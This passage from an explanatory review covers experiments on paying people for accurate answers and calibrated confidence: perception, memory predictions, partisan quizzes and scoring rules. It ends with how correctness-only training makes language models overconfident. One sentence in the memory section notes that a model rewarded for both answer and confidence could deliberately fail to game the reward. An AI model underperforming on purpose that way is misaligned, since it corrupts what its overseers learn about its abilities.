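Yechiam calculates that only 17% of experiments with 100 participants would detect an effect of 0.2, which helps explain decades of contradictory results. The Nairobi experiment was large, but its students were split among several tasks, with only about 150 for each bias at each bonus level. By the same calculation, it had roughly a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 on any one task.

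The confidence intervals are more informative than the significance tests. An effect of 0.2 would mean about 6 more right answers in 100 on the abstract base-rate problems and about 8 more on the abstract Wason task. The Nairobi data make gains that large implausible. On the intuitive versions, the same effect would mean 9 or 10 more, well within the range the data allow. The comparison with the pooled studies is loose, because they mostly compared pay with no pay, while the Nairobi experiment compared a very large bonus with a small one.

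A small average gain is therefore compatible with the finding that money does not eliminate these errors. Suppose that, of 100 people given a puzzle, 40 solve it without pay, 10 know how to solve it but go with their first impression, and 50 do not know how. A bonus that makes everyone think harder raises the number of right answers from 40 to 50, an effect size of about 0.2. The other 50 would still get it wrong even if the bonus were a hundred times larger. The conjunction-fallacy experiments had similar results. On average, 45% of unpaid people and 55% of paid people answered correctly.

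If this account is right, pay should mainly help people who know the method. Awasthi and Pratt's experiment fits that prediction, since only the high scorers on a test of perceptual ability clearly benefited. The Nairobi data do not clearly support it, because Enke and colleagues found no robust differences in the bonus's effect by grades or by scores on a reasoning test.

Lawson and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction online. They gave people simple problems to see which statistical rules they knew, and at least a day later gave them 12 harder problems that called for the same rules. Some participants could win 50 cents for a right answer to one randomly chosen problem. The unpaid group got an average of 58.9% right, and the group offered money did 1.7 percentage points better. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how many rules people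 knew.

Knowing the rule mattered far more than the bonus. In the unpaid group, people who had failed both simple problems on a rule got 26.5% of the matching harder ones right, while people who had solved both got 68.5%. But the bonus did not help those who knew the rule noticeably more than those who didn't. Little can be concluded from that alone, because paid participants took about as long as unpaid ones. Another group, which was told to reflect deeply on each problem, did take longer and got 2.7 percentage points more right, but again those who knew the rule gained no more than the others. Perhaps people can know a rule and still not see that a problem requires it, however long they look. If so, pay would help only people who are already close to seeing it, and a test of whether they know the rule would not identify them.

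### Difficulty as a limit on what pay can do

An accounting experiment compared easy and hard tasks more directly. Mohd‐Sanusi and Mohd‐Iskandar (2007), in *Audit judgment performance*, randomly assigned people to financial incentives, feedback or neither, and gave each of them a simple and a complex audit task. Incentives were associated with better judgments overall. Extra effort accounted for at least part of the improvement on the simple task, but not on the complex one. This finding concerns how the incentives worked, so it does not show that pay works only on easy tasks.

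A task can also be difficult because people have no way to check their answers. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) reanalyzed an experiment that varied the payment for two visual tasks, one with dots and one with angles. On the dots task, performance was up to 23.6% better in the highest quarter of payments than in the lowest. The angles were harder to perceive, and people could not verify their answers by trying harder. On that task, the largest improvement was about 2%.

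This may explain why researchers disagree about complexity. Garbers and Konradt found smaller effects of pay on less complex tasks, which seems to contradict the accounting experiment. But some tasks are complex because they have many steps, each of which a patient person can carry out and check. More work helps on those tasks, and it may help more than on a short task that most people already do well. The mammography problem takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but a student who doesn't think to count the healthy women who test positive can spend two more minutes on the same numbers and get the same answer. That student could still have lowered their confidence, but the bonus did not reward that.

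## Paying people for accurate confidence in perception and memory

Maël Lebreton and colleagues (2018) paid people for the accuracy of their confidence in four small experiments in Amsterdam. On each trial, participants saw two striped patches for 150 milliseconds and chose the one with the higher contrast. The computer then showed a stake, such as "You can win 1 euro" or "You can lose 1 euro", or no stake. Participants then stated their confidence in their choice, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They had first practiced on 144 pairs of patches while the computer adjusted the contrast until they got about 70% right.

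The stake appeared only after the patches had gone and the participant had chosen, so the money could not affect how closely they had looked. People also could not save their attention for valuable trials, because they did not know in advance which ones those would be. Accuracy did not vary with the stake in any of the experiments, so any change in overconfidence came from people stating different confidence in answers of the same quality.

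### Why the payment rewards honesty

The payment rule is called matching probability. Suppose a participant can win a euro and states 70% confidence. The computer draws a random number between 50 and 100. If the number is below 70, the participant wins the euro if their answer was right. If the number is higher, say 80, they get a lottery with an 80% chance of winning it, regardless of their answer. On trials with a possible loss, the same procedure determines whether they keep or lose a euro.

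Suppose the participant has a 70% chance of being right but states 90%. If the draw falls between 70 and 90, their payment depends on their answer, even though the lottery would have given them a better chance of winning. If they state 60% instead, a draw between 60 and 70 gives them a lottery with a worse chance than their answer. The misstatement makes no difference for any other draw, so an honest report gives the best chance of winning.

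The algebra is close to that of the Brier score. Let p be the probability that the answer is right and r the stated confidence. The draw falls below r with probability 2(r − 0.5), and the participant then wins with probability p. Draws above r contribute 1 − r² to the chance of winning. The total is

2p(r − 0.5) + 1 − r² = 1 − p + p² − (r − p)².

A misstatement costs (r − p)², exactly as it does under the Brier score, so small misstatements are just as cheap.

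Matching probability should lead anyone who wants the prize to report honestly, however they feel about risk, because the only outcomes are winning the prize or not. A payment based on the Brier score can instead tempt cautious people to report 50%, because that report earns the same amount whether they are right or wrong. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared three ways of asking for confidence. In their experiment, 113 students in Paris judged which of two circles contained more dots, and each reported confidence using either a plain rating scale, a Brier-type payment or matching probability. Confidence under matching probability came closest to what the students' accuracy implied it should be.

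*In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud, 2016) found that matching probability gave better discrimination, while a Brier-type payment reduced overconfidence, so matching probability is not the best method on every measure. Plain reports with no payment also did well, which suggests that people are not necessarily careless in reporting their confidence when they aren't paid for it.

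Matching probability also asks people to choose between betting on themselves and betting on a random device, and some may prefer to bet on themselves whatever the odds. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* compares this method with one in which people bet on themselves whichever option they choose. The two methods should produce the same reports if people care only about money, but the reports differed significantly. A preference for betting on oneself would raise stated confidence, but presumably for gains and losses alike, so it does not readily explain the Amsterdam results.

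### Better discrimination and a new bias

Lebreton and colleagues found that having any stake, whether a possible gain or a possible loss, improved discrimination. Separately, a possible gain raised confidence and a possible loss lowered it. In the table, a "step" is the move from a possible loss to no stake, or from no stake to a possible gain.

| Experiment | People | Effect of the stake on confidence | Effect of any stake on discrimination (meta-d′) |
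|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +2.1 points per step | +0.34 |
| 2, money for accurate confidence | 21 | +2.5 points per step | +0.40 |
| 2, money for a right choice | the same 21 | +1.9 points per step | +0.04 (not significant) |
| 3, stakes of 10 cents or €1 | 35 | 4.0 points higher for gains than for losses, plus 1.0 per euro | no trials without a stake |
| 4, stakes of 10 cents, €1 or €2 | 24 | 1.2 points lower per euro at risk, and higher for larger gains | no trials without a stake |

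Meta-d′ measures how much information a person's confidence carries about whether their choice was right. Unlike the raw difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, it does not depend on how confident the person is in general. An ideal observer who gets 70% of such choices right would have a meta-d′ of about 1.05, so an improvement of 0.34 is substantial. Larger stakes brought no further improvement in the third and fourth experiments. This fits Camerer and Hogarth's observation that paying people at all matters more than how much they are paid.

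Part of the improvement came from trials on which people had chosen wrongly. A person has more reason to doubt a wrong choice when the difference between the patches is clearer, and confidence followed this pattern more closely when money was at stake. Since the patches were no longer visible, people must have made better use of what they had already seen. They may have thought harder about it, or taken more care in placing the cursor. Both improvements in meta-d′ are consistent with either explanation.

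The bias, by contrast, raised or lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak. A uniform shift like this changes calibration but not AUROC. Since people were overconfident on average, possible gains made their calibration worse and possible losses made it better.

Lebreton and colleagues suggest that people treat their mood as information, so a pleasant prospect makes them feel surer of their answer. Two common ideas about motivation do not easily explain the results, because both predict that possible gains and possible losses would change overconfidence in the same direction. Overconfidence should have fallen with both if money made people more careful. It should have risen with both if people believe whatever they would like to be true, since someone who stands to lose a euro also hopes to be right. An experiment by Margaret Meloy and colleagues (2006),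 which Bröder and colleagues describe, supports the mood explanation. People who could earn money for accurate 90% ranges (ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten) gave narrower ranges that missed the truth far more often, and a better mood accounted for the increase in overconfidence.

The bias also barely reduced people's chance of winning. For someone who already overstates their confidence by five points, overstating it by two more lowers that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. Such a small penalty may be why the payment did not remove the bias, but it doesn't explain why gains and losses pushed confidence in opposite directions.

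### Paying for the answer instead

In the second experiment, the same people also did a version of the task in which the money depended only on whether their choice was right. Their confidence no longer affected their earnings, so they could not have been inflating it in the mistaken belief that high numbers win more. The bias remained, at 1.9 points per step, but discrimination no longer improved. It seems that payment improves discrimination only when it rewards accurate confidence, whereas the prospect of winning or losing something is enough to produce the bias.

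A learning task produced a larger bias. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues, 2019), 18 people learned by trial and error which of two symbols paid better. Some pairs led to gains and others to losses. Participants could also earn €5 bonuses for accurate confidence, again through matching probability. They learned equally well from both kinds of pair, but their confidence averaged 85% on the gain pairs and 77% on the loss pairs. On gain pairs, overconfidence reached 14 points when people saw only the result of the symbol they had chosen. It was only 2.5 points when they also saw what the other symbol would have paid, so the extra feedback removed most of the overconfidence that remained despite the bonus.

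Lebreton and colleagues point out that possible losses might either lower confidence regardless of how well calibrated people are, or make people better calibrated. These effects look the same when people start out overconfident. A task on which people are underconfident would separate them, because lower confidence would then make calibration worse. The perceptual experiments suggest that possible losses simply lower confidence, since the shift did not depend on the strength of the evidence.

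When the perceptual results came out, the University of Amsterdam's *Monetary incentives influence confidence judgements* (2018) mentioned that the team was already studying people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or a gambling addiction. *Metacognition and the effect of incentive motivation in two compulsive disorders* (Hoven, de Boer and colleagues, 2022) reported the results for 27 people with gambling disorder, 28 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 55 with neither. Confidence was 1.8 points lower when people could lose money than when nothing was at stake, and 1.3 points higher when they could gain money. Discrimination did not change with the stake in any group.

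Bröder and colleagues count this as a failure to replicate the improvement in discrimination. But Hoven and colleagues paid people for right choices, not for accurate confidence, and the original experiment had also found no improvement with that kind of payment. A software fault also gave people slightly clearer evidence on trials without a stake, which could have hidden a small benefit. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Hoven, Brunner and colleagues, 2022), an earlier brain-imaging study of 32 people, used the same kind of payment and also found the bias without the improvement. Its results are not independent, because 25 of the people took part in both studies. The evidence for the improvement therefore still comes from two experiments with 45 people in total, which no study in this group has contradicted or directly repeated.

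### One's own choices and other people's

If a good mood raises confidence, it should raise confidence in anything, including someone else's decision. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, tested this with 200 people who watched clouds of moving dots. Half judged which way the dots were moving, while the other half watched the computer make that judgment. The researchers told both groups to expect about 75% of the decisions to be right. After a decision, everyone learned whether they could win £1, lose £1 or neither, depending on how accurate their confidence in it was.

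The stakes biased confidence in both groups, but less among people who had only watched. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* reports the same pattern across four experiments. Money biased people's confidence in their own decisions substantially more than their beliefs about other hypotheses.

Mood alone doesn't predict that difference. Salem-Garcia and colleagues propose that a possible gain makes people give more weight to evidence for the chosen option, and that choosing it themselves strengthens the effect. Their simulations show that such a model can produce a bias in both groups, but it doesn't predict a smaller bias for the people who only watched, so the researchers had to add the effect of ownership separately. Mood could still account for the part of the bias that both groups shared.

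### Predicting one's own memory

Participants in the patch experiments could not change an answer they had already given, but people who predict their own future performance can earn a reward for accuracy by changing how they perform. Bröder and colleagues give the example of a person who must study a list of words and predict which ones they will recall. The person memorizes the first six words and gives each a 100% chance of recall, then gives every other word 0% and ignores it. Their predictions are perfect, but the experimenter learns nothing about how well they can judge their own memory. Someone without such a plan might study properly but leave out a word they remember at the test because they had predicted they would forget it. A model whose training reward depends on both its answer and its confidence has a similar opportunity to fail on purpose.

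Bröder and colleagues tried to close this loophole by also paying for memory. Their participants saw 60 German nouns for three seconds each and stated the chance that they would recall each one. After three minutes of puzzles, they had five minutes to type the words they remembered. Everyone earned 5 cents for the first word, 6 for the second, 7 for the third, and so on. Half could also win or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction.

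Someone who gave a word a 0% chance of being remembered and then remembered it could gain 10 cents on the prediction by keeping quiet, turning a 5-cent loss into a 5-cent gain. But the typical participant in the first experiment recalled about 22 words, and the 22nd word was worth 26 cents. Keeping quiet would have paid only for someone who remembered five words or fewer.

The scheme protects less well against the six-word plan, which pays 45 cents for the words and the full €3 for 60 perfect predictions, or €3.45 in total. Someone who recalls 22 words and predicts 0% for all 60 earns €4.21, so they do better by studying honestly. But someone who can recall only 15 words would earn €3.30 the same way, which is less than the plan pays. There is little sign that many people used the plan, because those with paid predictions recalled about as many words as the others and their predictions were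 far from perfect.

| Experiment | What earned money | Average prediction | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people) | Recall only | 38% | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | Recall and predictions | 50% | 14 | 0.46 |
| 2 (129 people) | Recall only | 44% | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Recall and predictions | 53% | 9 | 0.38 |

Gamma is related to AUROC. It compares all pairs of one remembered and one forgotten word that received different predictions, and equals the share of pairs in which the remembered word had the higher prediction minus the share in which the forgotten word did. A gamma of 0.35 means the remembered word had the higher prediction in about 68% of these pairs, and 0.46 means 73%.

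The improvement in discrimination was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second. Each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so the second could easily have missed a smaller one. In both experiments, people who weren't paid for their predictions were almost perfectly calibrated on average, and paying for predictions made people overconfident.

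Payment also failed to correct a known illusion. In the second experiment, the words appeared in four font sizes. People expect to remember words in large print better, although print size has little or no effect on memory. Participants with money at stake on their predictions were still misled by print size, and not significantly less than the others. This resembles the Nairobi results, in that money gives people a reason to be accurate but no information about which cues are worthless.

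### A payment that favors extreme predictions

The increase in overconfidence is harder to interpret because the payment for predictions did not reward honesty. A person who stated a probability r gained 5(2r − 1) cents if they recalled the word and lost the same amount if they forgot it. (For predictions below 50% the amount is negative, so forgetting the word earned money.) If the true probability of recall is p, the expected payment is

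5(2r − 1)p − 5(2r − 1)(1 − p) = 5(2r − 1)(2p − 1) cents.

This is a straight line in r, so the rule rewards exaggeration, just as a penalty for the absolute difference between probability and outcome does. The best prediction is 100% when p is above 50% and 0% when p is below 50%. The participants had good reason to notice this, because the experimenters told them that more extreme predictions meant larger wins and losses, had them try a slider that displayed the amounts, and tested them on the rule before they could start.

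Bröder and colleagues acknowledge that the rule encourages extreme predictions. They chose it because people struggle to understand proper scoring rules, and because earlier comparisons had found that linear rules give similar results.

At first sight, the rule could explain very little of the overconfidence. People forgot more than half of the words, so the most profitable prediction for a typical word was 0%. Moving every prediction further from 50% by the same proportion would also have lowered the average prediction, because it was below 50% in both groups without paid predictions. Instead, the average rose by 12 points in the first experiment and 9 in the second.

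But the rule can raise the average if people's beliefs are unevenly spread around 50%. Suppose a person thinks half the words have a 60% chance of recall and the other half a 16% chance. Their honest predictions average 38%, and their most profitable ones, 100% and 0%, average 50%. Those are the two averages in the first experiment. The payment rule could account for the whole increase, but only if people thought they would probably recall about half the words and then predicted almost nothing but 0% and 100%. Counting the predictions of 0% and 100% would show whether they did.

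Extreme predictions might explain some of the better discrimination in the first experiment. Gamma leaves out pairs of words with equal predictions. If people sort words into "sure to recall" and "sure to forget", the remaining pairs are mostly easy to tell apart, so gamma can rise without anyone getting better at judging their memory.

The Amsterdam experiments are a useful comparison because matching probability rewards honesty. Possible gains still raised confidence, so the effect doesn't require a linear payment. But the increase was about 2 points, compared with 9 to 12 in the memory experiments. The larger increase could come from the linear rule, from the instructions that only one group received, or from a difference between predicting one's memory and judging what one has just seen. Bröder and colleagues advise against paying for memory predictions. Their advice is sound for their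 payment rule, but their results don't show that a rule that rewards honesty would do the same damage.

### Better calibration through better exams

Two studies of real exams seem to show the opposite. Callender and colleagues (2016) and Sabater-Grande and colleagues (2023) rewarded students for accurately estimating how they had done, and the students became less overconfident. According to Bröder and colleagues, however, this was because their exam results improved, while their estimates did not come down.

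The reward may have led them to study harder, or to aim during the exam for the result they meant to claim, so the improvement does not show that they had become better judges of their own work. An earlier study of memory may have the same problem. Marcus Hasselhorn and colleagues (1987) asked 80 people to predict how many words they would recall from each of several lists, and offered half of them a chance to win a prize for accurate predictions. The people offered the prize underestimated their recall by 15%, and the others by 22%, but they could have adjusted their recall to fit their predictions. Two other studies offered students extra course credit for accurately predicting their exam results and found no significant effect on calibration.

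## Payments that change what people report: political quizzes and scoring rules

People sometimes know more than they say, so a payment can change their answers without adding to their knowledge. In political quizzes, small payments bring the answers of Democrats and Republicans closer together. Payment can also make reports less honest. In laboratory tests of a popular scoring rule, experimenters tell people the exact probability of an event and ask them to repeat it, but many report a different number once they see how the payment works.

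### What a partisan gains from a wrong answer

American surveys find that supporters of the two parties disagree about facts as well as policies. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, give an example from 1988, when unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% over eight years under a Republican president. More than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Some of the remaining strong Democrats may have believed their answer, while others may have known that unemployment had fallen but answered in support of their party, which political scientists call cheerleading.

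Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, describe this choice with a simple model. Suppose a Democrat thinks that the answer flattering to her party has a probability p of being right, and that giving it brings her satisfaction worth c. She also values honesty, so any answer is worth its probability of being right to her, and a reward of I for a right answer adds to that. The flattering answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c and the other answer (1 + I)(1 − p). She gives the flattering one whenever

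c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

If she is 90% sure that the flattering answer is wrong, p is 0.1, and she will give that answer only if her satisfaction from it is worth at least 0.8 without a reward, or 1.6 with a reward of 1. But if she has no idea which answer is right, p is 0.5 and the threshold is zero whatever the reward, so even slight loyalty to her party decides her answer. Because a reward for correct answers can't make people report the truth if they don't know it, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people to admit that they didn't know.

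### Two quizzes with money at stake

Their first experiment, in October 2008, involved 419 Democrats and Republicans in an internet survey. People had 20 seconds to answer each question, about topics such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under President Bush. About half of them received an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each right answer, so each right answer was worth roughly 17 cents. The researchers scored answers from 0 (most favorable to Republicans) to 1 (most favorable to Democrats). On the eight questions where unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed, the average gap between the parties was 55% smaller with pay (0.053) than without it (0.118).

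The second experiment, in 2012, had 795 Democrats and Republicans, who answered by moving a slider. A right answer earned between 10 cents and $1. One group could also choose "don't know" and earn between a fifth and a third of what a right answer paid.

| What earned money | Gap between the parties | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (a flat fee) | 0.145 | – |
| Right answers | 0.058 | 60% |
| Right answers and "don't know" | 0.028 | 80% |

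People in the last group chose "don't know" 48% of the time. The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess had about a 20% chance of being right. When "don't know" paid only 20% of the reward, people still chose it 46% of the time. Bullock and colleagues infer that these people thought their best guess was hardly better than a blind one. But people who preferred a certain payment, or who simply wanted to be honest, would make the same choice. In the version published in 2015, Bullock and colleagues stress that Americans know little about politics but often recognize how little they know.

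The fall in the gap from 0.058 to 0.028 is about what random "don't know" answers would produce. The researchers placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so each one narrows the gap automatically. If 48% of the answers in the group paid only for right answers had turned into "don't know" at random, the gap would have shrunk to 0.52 × 0.058, or 0.030. With the payment, many people chose to admit ignorance rather than guess, but the result gives no evidence that the guesses they gave up were more partisan than the rest.

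Prior and colleagues ran similar experiments in nationally representative surveys in 2004 and 2008, with payments of $1 or $2 for each right answer to five questions about the economy. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the person's own party, minus the percentage wrong in the other direction. Pay reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1, and the share of right answers rose from 32% to 36%.

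In 2008 another group received no money but read an appeal saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can". Bias was 9.9 points without any encouragement, 3.8 with the money and 3.4 with the appeal. The appeal hardly changed the share of right answers, which was 33.2% without it and 33.5% with it, but people's mistakes no longer favored their own party so strongly.

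Neither treatment made a difference among people who knew little about politics, as Bullock and colleagues' model would predict. Naming President Bush in the questions roughly halved the benefit of both treatments, though this could be due to chance.

### Beliefs, or what the researcher will mark correct

Even when payment narrows the gap between groups, the paid answers may not be the sincere ones. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, repeat an objection by the political scientist Adam Berinsky that people may give the answer they expect the researcher to count as correct. Someone who thinks the government hides the true unemployment rate can still collect the money by stating the official figure. Malka and Adelman also point out that payment did not make answers more accurate in the experiments of Bullock and colleagues, as one would expect if people had been hiding what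 they knew. This point is fair but not decisive, because two groups' answers can converge without more of them falling in the range that earns the money.

Prior and colleagues' appeal partly answers Berinsky's objection, because it worked without payment. But it also promised people a summary of how many questions they had answered correctly, so they still had some reason to think about which answers the researcher would count as correct.

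Cheerleading is also only one of several explanations for the gap. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, distinguish it from congenial inference, in which people search their memory one-sidedly and believe what they find. A person with no other information may also reason honestly from party reputation, for example that inflation probably fell under Reagan because Republicans manage the economy well. Pay can stop cheerleading, which changes only what people report, or it can lead them to search their memory more evenly, which changes their effort. Results from most of the quizzes don't show which of these happened.

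Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found a case in which it is hard to doubt that some people answered insincerely. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Trump's in 2017, labeled only A and B, and asked which crowd was larger. The answer was obvious, but Malka and Adelman report that 15% of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. So some people do knowingly give a false answer to support their side, though even here most Trump voters did not.

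Payment has reduced partisan gaps less on the questions that divide the parties most. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar asked questions such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Without payment, the gaps were mostly between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment narrowed them by about a third. People could also choose what information to consult before answering. Payment did not change their choices, which suggests that it affected what they reported more than how they looked for information. In a later study by the same researchers, the gaps on questions about COVID-19 were as large as 50 points, and neither 25 cents nor $1 for a right answer reduced them.

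Questions about the future are a better test because nobody knows the answers yet. In April 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked people to predict that month's confirmed COVID-19 cases. Democrats predicted more than Republicans, and paying for accuracy did not narrow the gap. Payment did greatly narrow the partisan gap in predictions of how many people would approve of Trump's handling of the pandemic. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) used bets on future events, requests for honesty and other methods to study whether people who said fraud decided the 2020 election believed it. They conclude that nearly all of them appeared to believe it, about half of them confidently.

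The early experiments now appear to have found unusually large effects. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* describes Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies from two decades of this research. Methods for getting more honest answers reduced partisan gaps by about a quarter on average, and payment for right answers reduced them by about a third. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports another study by Graham, in which the parties' different views of the economy after the 2024 election also seemed largely sincere.

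The amount of money matters less than whether a person's own answer determines their payment. Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews paid everyone for correct answers, but in one version the payment depended on a group vote. The partisan gap was about 5 percentage points when people's own answers determined their earnings and 13 when they voted. A single vote rarely changes the result, so voters can support their party and lose almost no money on average.

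### Turning a score into a chance of winning

The quizzes mostly paid for answers. Economists often use the binarized scoring rule to learn how likely people think something is. The rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui introduced in 2013, converts a Brier-type score into a chance of winning a fixed prize.

Suppose a computer has picked either a red urn or a blue urn, and a participant reports a probability q that it picked the red one. The participant wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. Either way, the chance of winning is one minus the Brier score. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 can be used to produce these chances. If the urn is red, the participant wins when at least one of the numbers is below q. If it is blue, the participant wins when at least one is above q.

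Let p be the true probability of red. The overall chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²,

which is highest when q = p, for the same reason as with the Brier score. The fixed prize keeps attitudes to risk out of the decision, as it does in matching probability, the rule that Lebreton and colleagues used in Amsterdam. A cautious person and a gambler should both want the highest chance of the $8, so both should report honestly.

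The two rules have the same formula for reports of 50% or more. They differ in what people see, because the binarized rule turns each report into a pair of chances of winning, one for each possible outcome. The table shows these pairs and the overall chance of winning when red is 80% likely.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
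| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Moving from 80% to 70% gives up 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely, the move loses an average of one percentage point, or only eight cents. It looks worthwhile to anyone who compares only the two middle columns, which leave out how likely each color is.

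### When people already know the probability

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under this rule. Experimenters usually cannot see what a person believes, so the researchers told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that the computer would pick the red urn, such as "8 in 10", and then asked them to report it. Each student did this ten times, and each version of the experiment had about 60 students. The instructions said that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. In the main version, the screen also showed the two chances of winning for any report they were considering.

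With all this information, 41.5% of reports were false. The rate was 25% when the true chance was 50% and 53% otherwise. False reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, so they were not accidental clicks. When the true chance was not 50%, over half of the false reports fell between the true chance and 50%, and about a third were too extreme. Only 15% of the students reported the true chance all ten times.

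Danz and colleagues then ran a version in which students still heard that honesty gave them the best chance of winning the $8, but not what the chances were. The share of false reports fell to 22%, reports no longer shifted toward 50%, and half of the students were truthful every time. In another version, students started without the numbers but saw after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their share of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. The students evidently understood the question, but answered it less honestly as they learned about the payment.

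Some students had trouble combining the two chances of winning, one for each urn, into an overall chance. When the researchers supplied a calculator for this, false reports at chances other than 50% fell from 53% to 40%, still twice the 20% among students who saw no numbers. Other students seem to have wanted protection against the less likely outcome. One believed that reporting 50%, which gives a 75% chance of winning with either urn, would earn the most, but that is true only if red and blue are equally likely. The rule was meant to neutralize dislike of risk, and students who were more cautious in a separate set of gambles did not misreport more often. The way the paired chances looked apparently drew students toward 50%, an effect that a theory about the overall chance of winning leaves out.

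In a last test, the researchers did not ask about beliefs. They told people the probability of red, showed them the pairs of chances as a plain menu and asked which pair they wanted. The large majority did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and their choices again leaned toward the center. This is strong evidence against the rule, because people have no reason to report honestly if doing so gets them a pair they like less.

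Researchers rarely need to ask people for a probability they have just been told, but the same students also gave estimates that required some judgment, after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. With full information on the payment, 33% of these estimates were more than 15 points from the correct value, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other conditions. When the correct value was not close to 50% or to certainty, students who saw the payment numbers answered exactly 50% four times as often as students who did not (11.6% against 2.9%).

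The distortion can also hide overconfidence. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on competition in which people add numbers and then estimate their rank in a group of four. When participants weren't told the details of the payment, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, but the difference disappeared when participants were told. A payment that pulls stated confidence toward the middle will make overconfident people look better calibrated even if they are no better at judging their own work. That may explain part of the fall in overconfidence that Hollard and colleagues found under a Brier-type payment.

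*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzes the original Pittsburgh data and confirms the pull toward the center. This is evidence that the calculations are correct, but not that other people would behave the same way.

In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon used new participants to compare the binarized rule with a method related to matching probability and with simply asking, without paying for accuracy. People took longer with both payment methods and found them harder, and neither method improved accuracy on average. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than simply asking, even among people who were good with numbers. Under the other payment method, people who were good with numbers made smaller errors, and those who found it difficult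 often worked harder and were more accurate as a result. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which payment rules that reward honesty outperformed unpaid questions, so the advantage of simply asking may depend on the task or on how much people learn about the rule.

### Reasons to misreport

The partisans in the quizzes had a reason to misreport before anyone offered them money. Payment helped when they had a better answer in mind and cared less about supporting their party than about a few cents. The Pittsburgh students had no reason to report, say, an 80% chance as 70% until the payment rule attached a more attractive pair of odds to the lower number.

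Some people in both groups also preferred a safe option. In the quiz, people chose "don't know" nearly half the time, giving up the chance of a full reward for a small certain payment. In the laboratory, some students reported 50% because it guaranteed them the same odds whichever urn it was. "Don't know" is an honest answer from someone who doesn't know, but a student who has just read that the chance is 80% and reports 50% is giving a false answer. A payment can therefore include a safe option without distorting reports, provided that the option attracts only people who really are unsure.

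This complicates combining the two kinds of experiment. If researchers asked Democrats and Republicans for probabilities and explained the binarized rule in full, both sides' reports would probably move toward 50% and the gap between them would shrink. Payment would seem to have exposed cheerleading even if every partisan had been sincere. Including a group that is told only that honesty pays best would help to separate the two effects, since the Pittsburgh students' reports did not shift toward the center under that instruction. This approach depends on people taking the experimenter's word, and only one of the 60 students who received no numbers asked to see the payment rule afterward.

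## Training a language model with a reward for calibrated confidence

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a language model no incentive to express doubt, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful deduction.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, first learned to predict text and then went through post-training, which shaped it into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with improving factuality. But *GPT 4*, a copy of the description OpenAI published at the release, reports that the model was "highly calibrated" before post-training and less so afterward. GPT-4's post-training relied heavily on people's ratings of its answers, so the drop in calibration was an early sign of the problem but not a test of correctness-only training.

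In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correctness. During training, its average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students, rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and its confidence varied less and less between answers.

Ma and colleagues base their explanation on what the reward measures, which is a model's expected accuracy on a question, or the total probability it gives to right outputs. A model that always produces the same right output, word for word, gets the maximum and also looks completely certain. A model that divides all its probability between two right outputs does equally well, so Ma and colleagues overstate the point when they write that any optimal model must end up producing only one. But the reward does nothing to preserve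 such a spread, and a model that has become certain on its training problems may stay certain on new ones that it gets wrong.

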